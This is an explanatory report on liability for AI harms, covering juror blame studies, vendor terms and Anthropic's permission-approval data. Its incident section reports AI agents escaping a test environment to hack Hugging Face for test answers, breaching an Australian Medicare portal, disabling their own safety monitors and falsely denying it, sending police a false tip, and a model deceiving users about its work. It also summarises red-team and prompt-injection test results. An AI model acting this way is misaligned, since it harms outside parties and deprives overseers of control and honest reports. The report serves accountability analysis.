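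Each mock juror then judged two of four cases in which neither the AI's user nor the company behind it had meant to do harm. In one, a restaurant owner gave an AI system the password to a server that he shared with an electronics shop and asked it to fix his slow website. The server was full, so the AI deleted old data without asking. Most of the data belonged to the shop's owner, who lost $100,000. The shop's owner had set up the shared account and ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases involved a leaked novel, a harmful weight-loss plan and a fake kidnapping call.

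The mock jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often for the leaked novel and the deleted data, where the AI's behaviour had contributed directly to the loss. One juror wrote that the AI deserved most of the blame because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. Another gave it a smaller share because teaching it not to reveal confidential material was the company's job.

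Everyone then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three parties. In the novel case, for example, an author had emailed his unpublished book to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The company used the upload to train its system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Three mock jurors, called A, B and C here, gave identical answers at first but diverged when they could no longer blame the AI.

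| Answer | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100%. Juror C reduced the company's share and more than doubled the author's. A common American rule reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under that rule, the author could recover $90,000 under Juror A's division, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

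Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame to the victim or user "leakage" and measure it in two ways. The broader measure uses Juror A's answer as the standard and counts any answer in which the victim's or user's share rose by more than a small margin, so B and C both count. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had faulted the AI. The narrower measure uses Juror B's answer as the standard and counts only answers that gave the victim or user more than proportional scaling would, so only C counts. By that measure, blame leaked in 27% of answers, excluding two that had put all the fault on the AI and so had no proportions to preserve.

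Whether 73% or 27% is the relevant figure depends on how much of the AI's share one thinks the company should have taken. If a deployer is responsible for its AI system's mistakes as an employer is for an employee's, the company should have taken the whole share, and the figure is 73%. If the AI is more like a bankrupt wrongdoer, whose share American courts usually divide among the others in proportion to their fault, the figure is 27%. By the broader measure, the company took all or nearly all of the AI's share in about a quarter of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues count answers and do not average the points that moved, so their results do not show what share of the AI's fault the company took overall.

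Some of this shift in fault may be justified. The cases included real mistakes by the victims, and a mock juror who thinks again about the deleted data may reasonably decide that the shop's owner should have made backups. Some mock jurors may also have simply changed their minds, since the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new about the AI's legal position. But some did think the machine's fault should pass to the deployer. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

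Nguyen and colleagues also asked the mock jurors how much they thought the AI systems they personally used could plan, control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. Their answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to the AI in the story. Together with the small effects of Tony's guitar and of human-like wording, this suggests that what the AI does in the story matters more than how human it seems.

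People may also hold one party at fault but expect another to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, whose participants held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. A juror with that view could assign much of the fault to the user without realising that, under some rules, this reduces the amount the developer has to pay.

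### From online stories to juries and prevention

In the last stage, a calculator showed the mock jurors what each division of fault would mean in money. Some learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that pays a victim nothing if his or her share of the fault reaches 50%. If jurors adjusted their findings to get the payment they wanted, many answers should have crossed the threshold. Only 10 of 258 did, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only of rules without thresholds. One mock juror claimed to be keeping the same division "with a small adjustment" and lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation.

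Real jurors might behave differently. These participants worked alone, online, for about 48 minutes, and no one challenged their reasoning. Jurors hear lawyers for each side argue over the facts, then have to reach a verdict together. The vignettes also settled the facts in advance. Participants in the bank experiments knew that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts and that better testing could have anticipated it, but in a real case the developer would probably dispute both points. Real verdicts can't easily confirm the leakage either. Juries can't assign fault to the AI system, so their verdicts don't show how much blame they would have given it.

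The experiments are even less informative about prevention, because participants usually learned beforehand who could have prevented the harm. Nguyen and colleagues had them answer yes-or-no questions about whether each party should have prevented it and could have done so with reasonable effort. Participants then generally divided fault in line with their answers. In 84% of comparisons between parties that had unintentionally contributed to the harm, they assigned at least as much fault to a party with more of this obligation and ability as to one with less. So people do connect blame with preventive duties, but each question came with a one-line description. For the deleted data, participants read that the company could "easily" have built a feature that asked before deleting files. They did not have to judge whether that was true, or whether busy users would read such a request before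 clicking "yes".

People can also assign similar blame for failures that need different remedies. In the bank experiments, the developer received a blame score of 78 when it had ignored an alarming test result and 82 when it had tested too little, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule requiring testing might have helped when the developer tested too little. When it ignored the result, it had already done the test, so only a rule or a person with the power to stop the release would have made a difference.

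Of Carro and Lagnado's questions, the one closest to prevention asked how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. In the versions with a careless developer, participants put the chance at 57 to 59 out of 100 without Henry's contribution, but only about 28 without the developer's. Perhaps they thought another user would eventually have set off the same behaviour, which would be a good reason to concentrate on the developer. But "without the developer's contribution" could mean that the company had tested the system properly or that it had never built it, and only proper testing is a safeguard that a regulator could ask for.

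## What AI companies build in and what they leave to users

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and watch for attacks afterwards. Under their contracts, users are still responsible for checking what the models write and supervising what agents do. Users can do some of this well because they know their own work. They are much worse at spotting one dangerous action among dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has now automated most of that job in its coding agent.

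### What people agree to when they use a chatbot

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to people who use ChatGPT privately, except in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which have their own version. Users agree to check the output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and not to rely on it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI says it is constantly working to make its services more reliable, but it does not guarantee that they are accurate, and people use the output at their "sole risk".

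OpenAI limits the compensation it will pay a user to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. Users who don't opt out within 30 days must also take most disputes to an arbitrator individually, not as a group. OpenAI applies these limits only as far as the law permits, and courts may not enforce them all. Where the limits hold, having to compensate users gives the company little reason to make ChatGPT more accurate, although it may still lose customers if the chatbot keeps misleading them.

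The same terms forbid people to use output about a person for decisions that could affect them legally or materially, such as those on credit, jobs or housing. If the clerk at the letting agency pasted an applicant's references into her own ChatGPT account and relied on the summary, she would break this rule even if the summary were correct. OpenAI would find it hard to enforce the rule through the model, because a request to summarise a letter looks much the same whether the user is choosing a tenant or tidying old files. The rule protects the applicant only if the clerk has read it and her employer gives her time to follow it.

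The software firm that built the tenant-screening assistant would have a business contract instead. Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers were "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy. OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects and that it would run a security programme with regular risk assessments, but not that the output would be correct.

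Those terms also required customers to cover the damages and legal fees if an outsider sued OpenAI over their apps. The software firm might therefore have had to pay if the rejected applicant sued OpenAI. The contract capped most liability on both sides at a year's fees, but the cap did not apply to this duty or to OpenAI's promise to defend customers accused of infringing intellectual property by using its services.

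OpenAI still makes that kind of promise to business customers in its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November. The promise covers claims that a model's output infringes a third party's intellectual property. Customers lose the protection if they knew or should have known of the problem, or if they disabled or ignored OpenAI's filters and safety features. This is close to strict liability with a defence against careless victims, and it gives customers a financial reason to leave the filters on.

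The service terms contain no similar promise about invented debts or deleted files. OpenAI controls much of the copyright risk because it chooses the training data, and it also has a good deal of control over how often its models invent things. Customers decide what to do with a false statement, which might justify treating the two risks differently, but a similar promise could still cover errors that a customer had no reasonable way to catch.

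The duty to check is easier to defend for some professional uses. OpenAI tells buyers of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and to use their own professional judgment about patients. Doctors have the training to do that, though not always the time. OpenAI's service terms also state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, even though it sells this product to hospitals and clinics.

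Companies that publish a model's weights usually promise less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard licence under which developers provide software "as is" and accept no liability for it. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers can inspect and adapt it freely, but has to provide its own filters and monitoring.

### How the work divides for agents

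In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what a dot does and shares on their behalf, and require them to oversee it by giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing its actions and communications. If the dot can spend money, users must also monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

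This duty conflicts with the purpose of the product. People want an always-on agent so they can do other things, and reviewing every message it sends would use up much of the time it saves. OpenAI asks only for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which is sensible but vague. The user has to guess how much oversight is enough, and after a loss it will be easy to say there was too little. A fair duty, by Porter and colleagues' standard, should be clear and feasible.

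OpenAI builds protections into its agents. Its *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, lists confirmations before high-impact actions, refusals of forbidden tasks, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. On the same page, OpenAI tells users that these measures do not remove all risk and that they should keep monitoring the agent. The table combines this page with OpenAI's two sets of terms.

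| Matter | What OpenAI does | What it leaves to users and deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Works to improve it, without a guarantee | Check output before using or sharing it |
| Access to files and accounts | Supplies the controls | Decide what the agent may use |
| High-impact actions | Makes the agent ask first | Read the request, then approve or refuse |
| Instructions hidden in web pages | Monitors for them | Supervise the agent on certain sites |
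| Other companies' apps | May review or remove them, with no obligation to | Add only apps they know and trust |
| Copyright claims over output | Covers business customers, with exceptions | Keep filters and safety features on |

Deployers can change some of these protections. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents for companies need a person's approval by default before they write or change something, but whoever creates an agent can alter this. A manager who knows the work may have good reasons to change the default, but an employee who later uses the agent might not realise that it no longer needs approval.

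OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a guide to its desktop app and its coding agent Codex, describes two controls. A sandbox, or sealed-off area, limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. An approval setting determines when the agent must ask before acting. In the mode OpenAI recommends for most tasks, the agent can edit files in its current workspace but must ask before it uses the internet or works outside that workspace. In a second mode, another automated system answers those requests. In a third, called full access, the agent can edit any file on the computer and go online without asking. OpenAI warns that this significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks.

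The sandbox is a fully built-in safeguard. Approval requests are only partly built in, because the company provides them but their protection depends on how the user responds.

Users also depend on the developer for an honest account of what an agent has done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about its work. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes the decision as a delay. OpenAI instead ran dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned. Care by users could not have replaced that decision, because users can hardly review an action that the agent conceals or misreports.

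### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise an agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as deliberately conservative. Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

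*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people used Claude Code, found that users steadily shifted towards letting it run without manual approval, and attributed this partly to growing trust. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

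These two trends are compatible because someone who no longer approves each step can still watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong. An experienced programmer may do this better than a beginner who approves everything. But interruption works only if the person is watching and has time to act before the harm is done, and a single command can delete a database in a moment.

By the summer of 2026, users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They seem to pay more attention to a plan, which they see once and can compare with what they wanted, than to a long series of technical commands.

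Anthropic then tested how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI system that reviews each action before it happens. The table shows the outcomes, with some figures calculated from the published totals.

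| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have provided very little extra protection, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. Together they would have caught 943, or just under 90%.

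Testers got worse as they tired, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Shorter sessions would not solve the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and many of them presumably pass 50 requests in a session quite often.

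The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because a mistake in the test environment could not destroy anything of theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that real users could be several times as careful as the testers and do worse than the automated check.

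Evidence from ordinary use also favors the automated check over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from people who let Anthropic use their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

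A permission request is in effect a warning that stops the work until someone responds. If people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably protects users less. But a reader may notice a false statement about a familiar subject more easily than a bad command.

Stronger wording may not help much either. The setting that turns off all of Claude Code's permission requests has "dangerously" in its name, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, where bypassing checks is much safer, and Anthropic did not test a milder name for comparison. Still, many users were willing to go ahead despite the alarming name.

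### Moving the check from the user to the machine

Before Anthropic changed the default, people tired of approving every step had two main alternatives, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could use a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, or they could turn off approval requests altogether. Asking for approval at every step therefore led some people to choose the least cautious setting, so judging the product by how many requests it was designed to make would have overstated its safety.

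From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used the automated check, called auto mode, by default. It allows safe actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

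In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch. A hurried employee might have approved the command because it included the access they had asked for.

The automated check also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with artificial examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than Claude's usual errors, so 7% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but somebody will eventually try such attacks on real users.

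Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access, so OpenAI's review also stopped many attacks. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with all permission checks off. In this test, most of Claude's protection came from the model itself, which developers train and users cannot change.

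That comparison needs some care because Anthropic commissioned it, the researchers replaced both companies' browser tools with their own, and OpenAI soon released a new version of its review system. Even so, the difference between the models was larger than any a user could make by choosing a stricter setting.

Developers can fairly expect less of users in auto mode, because a user who never sees an action has no chance to stop it, while one who is asked to approve it has at least a small chance. The user may still be responsible for choosing the task or giving the agent too much access. But if the check lets through a command that deletes a customer's records, the failure is mainly in a safeguard that the developer designed and recommended. Continuing to treat the user as the supervisor would put them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a failure they had little control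 over.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. This is more reasonable than asking them to review everything, because such changes are rare and users can often recognise them in advance. A team could also require a second person's approval for these changes, which would be impractical for every command.

### Why companies leave some choices open

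Companies don't fix every setting themselves, mainly because the same action can be useful in one place and harmful in another. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) aim for safe use "while maximizing your control over how you use them". In Anthropic's programming example, sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may expose company secrets. Anthropic's automated check therefore first looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

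This example supports a narrower role for users than OpenAI's terms give them. The developer needs information about the user's situation, but it can often get this without making the user approve each step. A programmer, or their employer, can specify once which destinations are trusted and which files are confidential, and the software can then apply those rules each time. Software is better than people at such repetitive checks, while people know their own purposes and are reasonably good at judging plans.

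Even good automated checks leave some choices to users. Under Anthropic's rules, auto mode never approves sending private data or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that can leave the mode or run the command themselves. This keeps the tool useful for unusual work and makes the exception deliberate. An employer can remove the choice by fixing the setting for everyone. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

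As with the chemist's filter, the user's choice is harder to defend when the harm falls on somebody else. A developer could allow full access for a programmer's private project and require a second approval when an agent can reach customers' records, but it usually depends on deployers to tell it which case applies.

### Promises about testing and oversight

Users have no control over most of what happens before an AI system is released, so the public depends on promises that companies make to governments or announce themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts list under SpaceX.

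*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved.

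The structure resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers before anything goes wrong. If the signatories carry it out, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw will have a team to report it to, and board members will find it harder to claim ignorance. The structure also faces the conflict Thompson described between independence and inside knowledge, since the internal team knows the company well but depends on it for promotion, and the company hires the outside auditor that judges it.

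The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

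The auditors have no deadline. They may start before the companies have settled the standards, and each company will write its own. An auditor can then determine whether a company follows its own rules without determining whether those rules are strict enough. The Accord lists hacking and biological and chemical dangers among the risks to monitor. An invented debt in a tenant's file might come under "alignment", but few boards are likely to start with errors of that kind.

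The promises are voluntary and create no new legal requirements. Trump called them morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also lists "police yourselves" among the terms. In the surveys by YouGov and Gallup, companies' own efforts were the least popular safeguard. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Independent audits might reassure some of them if the public learns the results.

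Two months after the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive announced a more costly decision that the company had made on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

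Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack, for example, depends on which safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Amodei's view is close to that of Saeri and colleagues' panel, and it assigns ordinary users much less responsibility than the usual terms of service do.

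The six-week delay shows that a leading company can stop for a while, even when its rivals are only months behind. Saeri and colleagues' panel had doubted that companies would accept the costs of such delays unless someone made them. But the length of the delay doesn't show whether the company uses the time well. Outsiders can judge the result only if they can compare the model's safety with what it would otherwise have been, or at least see what standard Anthropic required before it resumed. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They would be better able to judge the result than people who only read the announcement.

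## Who answered for incidents with AI agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, switched off safety monitoring and sent false information to public bodies. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. In the four incidents examined first, the companies were testing or using the agents themselves, so the developer was also the deployer. Both companies admitted what their agents had done, and the governments and police involved complained mainly about how long it took them to find out.

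### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and some escaped the sealed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) had reported in July, but none of these actions improved their test scores.

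OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the breach. It had deliberately left off many of the safeguards in its public products, because refusals would have hidden how well the model could hack. That is a good reason to turn off refusals during such a test, but not to go without monitoring, which doesn't stop the model from showing its skills. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The testing itself was normal practice, according to Scientific American, but Stephen Casper of Harvard told the magazine that monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions should be standard.

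OpenAI also had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, which the test rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later, the agents were so active that they caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, but the people in charge of the repair didn't realize that agents were using the system to communicate.

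This was the problem of many hands inside a single company. One team had seen the behaviour, another handled the alert, and a third dealt with the outage. But the case is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble of this kind. It was testing these models because they might be able to hack, and its staff had seen agents exceed their limits six weeks before the attack.

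Hugging Face could do much less to prevent the intrusion, because nobody knew about the flaws in its systems. Its security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. In OpenAI's first announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and did not blame it.

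In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its own failures, including the missing monitors and the slow response to early warnings. This comes close to accepting responsibility for preventing it, and most Britons in YouGov's poll blamed the AI company for such incidents. OpenAI also called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it sound partly like a general hazard of advanced AI. Other developers may well face the same danger, but OpenAI had chosen to run these tests without its monitors.

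OpenAI withdrew the main model responsible, paused part of its training for new models and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring in tests and training whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue, which is a much better default for someone who has to decide quickly with incomplete information.

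OpenAI is also now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. When it could not get the data it wanted from one public body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had at first dated the breach to 18 July.)

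The direct harm was small. The portal held totals, not patients' records, and the government found no sign that the agent had obtained personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". The government had to close the portal, which researchers used, and move the data to more secure systems. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

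OpenAI could have prevented the breach by giving the agent the protections that its public models have. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have secured the portal better. Marles compared the portal's security to a fence that was not particularly high, but he put the emphasis on the agent that climbed it, because nobody had asked it to. This seems right as a matter of blame, since weak security doesn't entitle anyone to break in. It matters less for prevention, because Services Australia also has to keep out criminals, who can use the same flaw. The official inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies failed to notice the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

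OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, the agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The government therefore added to the delay, although a phone call from OpenAI to a senior official might have saved most of those nine days.

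Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. OpenAI said publicly that "our models took actions we did not intend". Few people had accused OpenAI of intending the breach, and the statement, though accurate, did not address whether the company should have prevented it.

The delay could have caused further harm, because the flaw the agent found stayed open all summer and someone else could have found it. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI had a record of the incident and Services Australia had not heard about it. In a case like this, telling the affected party is a way to prevent another breach as well as part of owning up to the first.

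The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring to catch the next problem early. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes how two of OpenAI's agents weakened that protection in October while doing routine programming work for the company. On 3 October, an agent fixing a testing system switched off security alerts after being told not to post messages in the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not.

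In these cases, the agents damaged OpenAI's ability to notice anything worse. The company had also seen several other agents start software with the monitoring off. It said it had no satisfying explanation and could not tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid being watched. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct an overeager agent, but they would do little to stop one that evades monitoring.

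The programmers worked for the developer, but they were users in the sense that they gave the agents instructions. It is hard to say they should have prevented the problem, because asking an agent not to post in a chat app is an ordinary request, and few people would think to add that the security alerts must stay on. The programmer who received the false denial also had no reason to think anything was wrong. OpenAI, however, could set up its systems so that an agent cannot change its own monitor, in line with the principle of least privilege.

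OpenAI published its account on 20 October, 17 days after the first incident. The timing mattered less than in Australia because no outside organisation needed the information to protect itself. But if the company had said nothing, outsiders reassured by its new monitoring could not have known about the gap.

### The false tip to the police

In Anthropic's incident on 18 July, which involved no hacking, the company had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page did not include a description.

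The Philadelphia police system flagged Claude's false homicide tip as spam, and nobody investigated it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The police still objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (quoted in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). A believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person or given a family false hope.

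Anthropic could have prevented this easily. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. One more line in the instructions might have been enough. Using copies of web pages would have been safer still, because nothing the model typed could have reached anyone. The police had few options, because a tip line has to accept messages from strangers.

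The same review of past tests found other incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic described the models' actions as unintended and published a report on them on 9 October. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Some abilities are hard to test without the internet, so accepting this restriction suggests that the company thought the missing line was only part of the problem.

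### Late discovery and late notice

Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Albanese had made a similar criticism over Medicare. The table shows separately how long each company took to discover what had happened and how long it then took to tell those affected. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) is the source for the date Anthropic notified the police.

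| Incident | When it happened | When the company discovered it | When it told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Medicare breach | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

The police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83. Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone there had noticed the tip, and it told the police within about two weeks of noticing. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia after recording the breach. Better monitoring would have shortened Anthropic's delay, while OpenAI also needed someone with a clear duty to contact the victim.

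On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned every AI company that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". President Trump had announced the task force a few days earlier, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Force told companies to report incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with the police and add safeguards to prevent the same failures from recurring. It expected Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help the organisations and any Americans its models had harmed.

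The statement called this process "not optional", although the accord that the companies had signed in September was voluntary. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But Curi and colleagues point out that the Force did not say what would happen to a company that disobeyed. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warnings.

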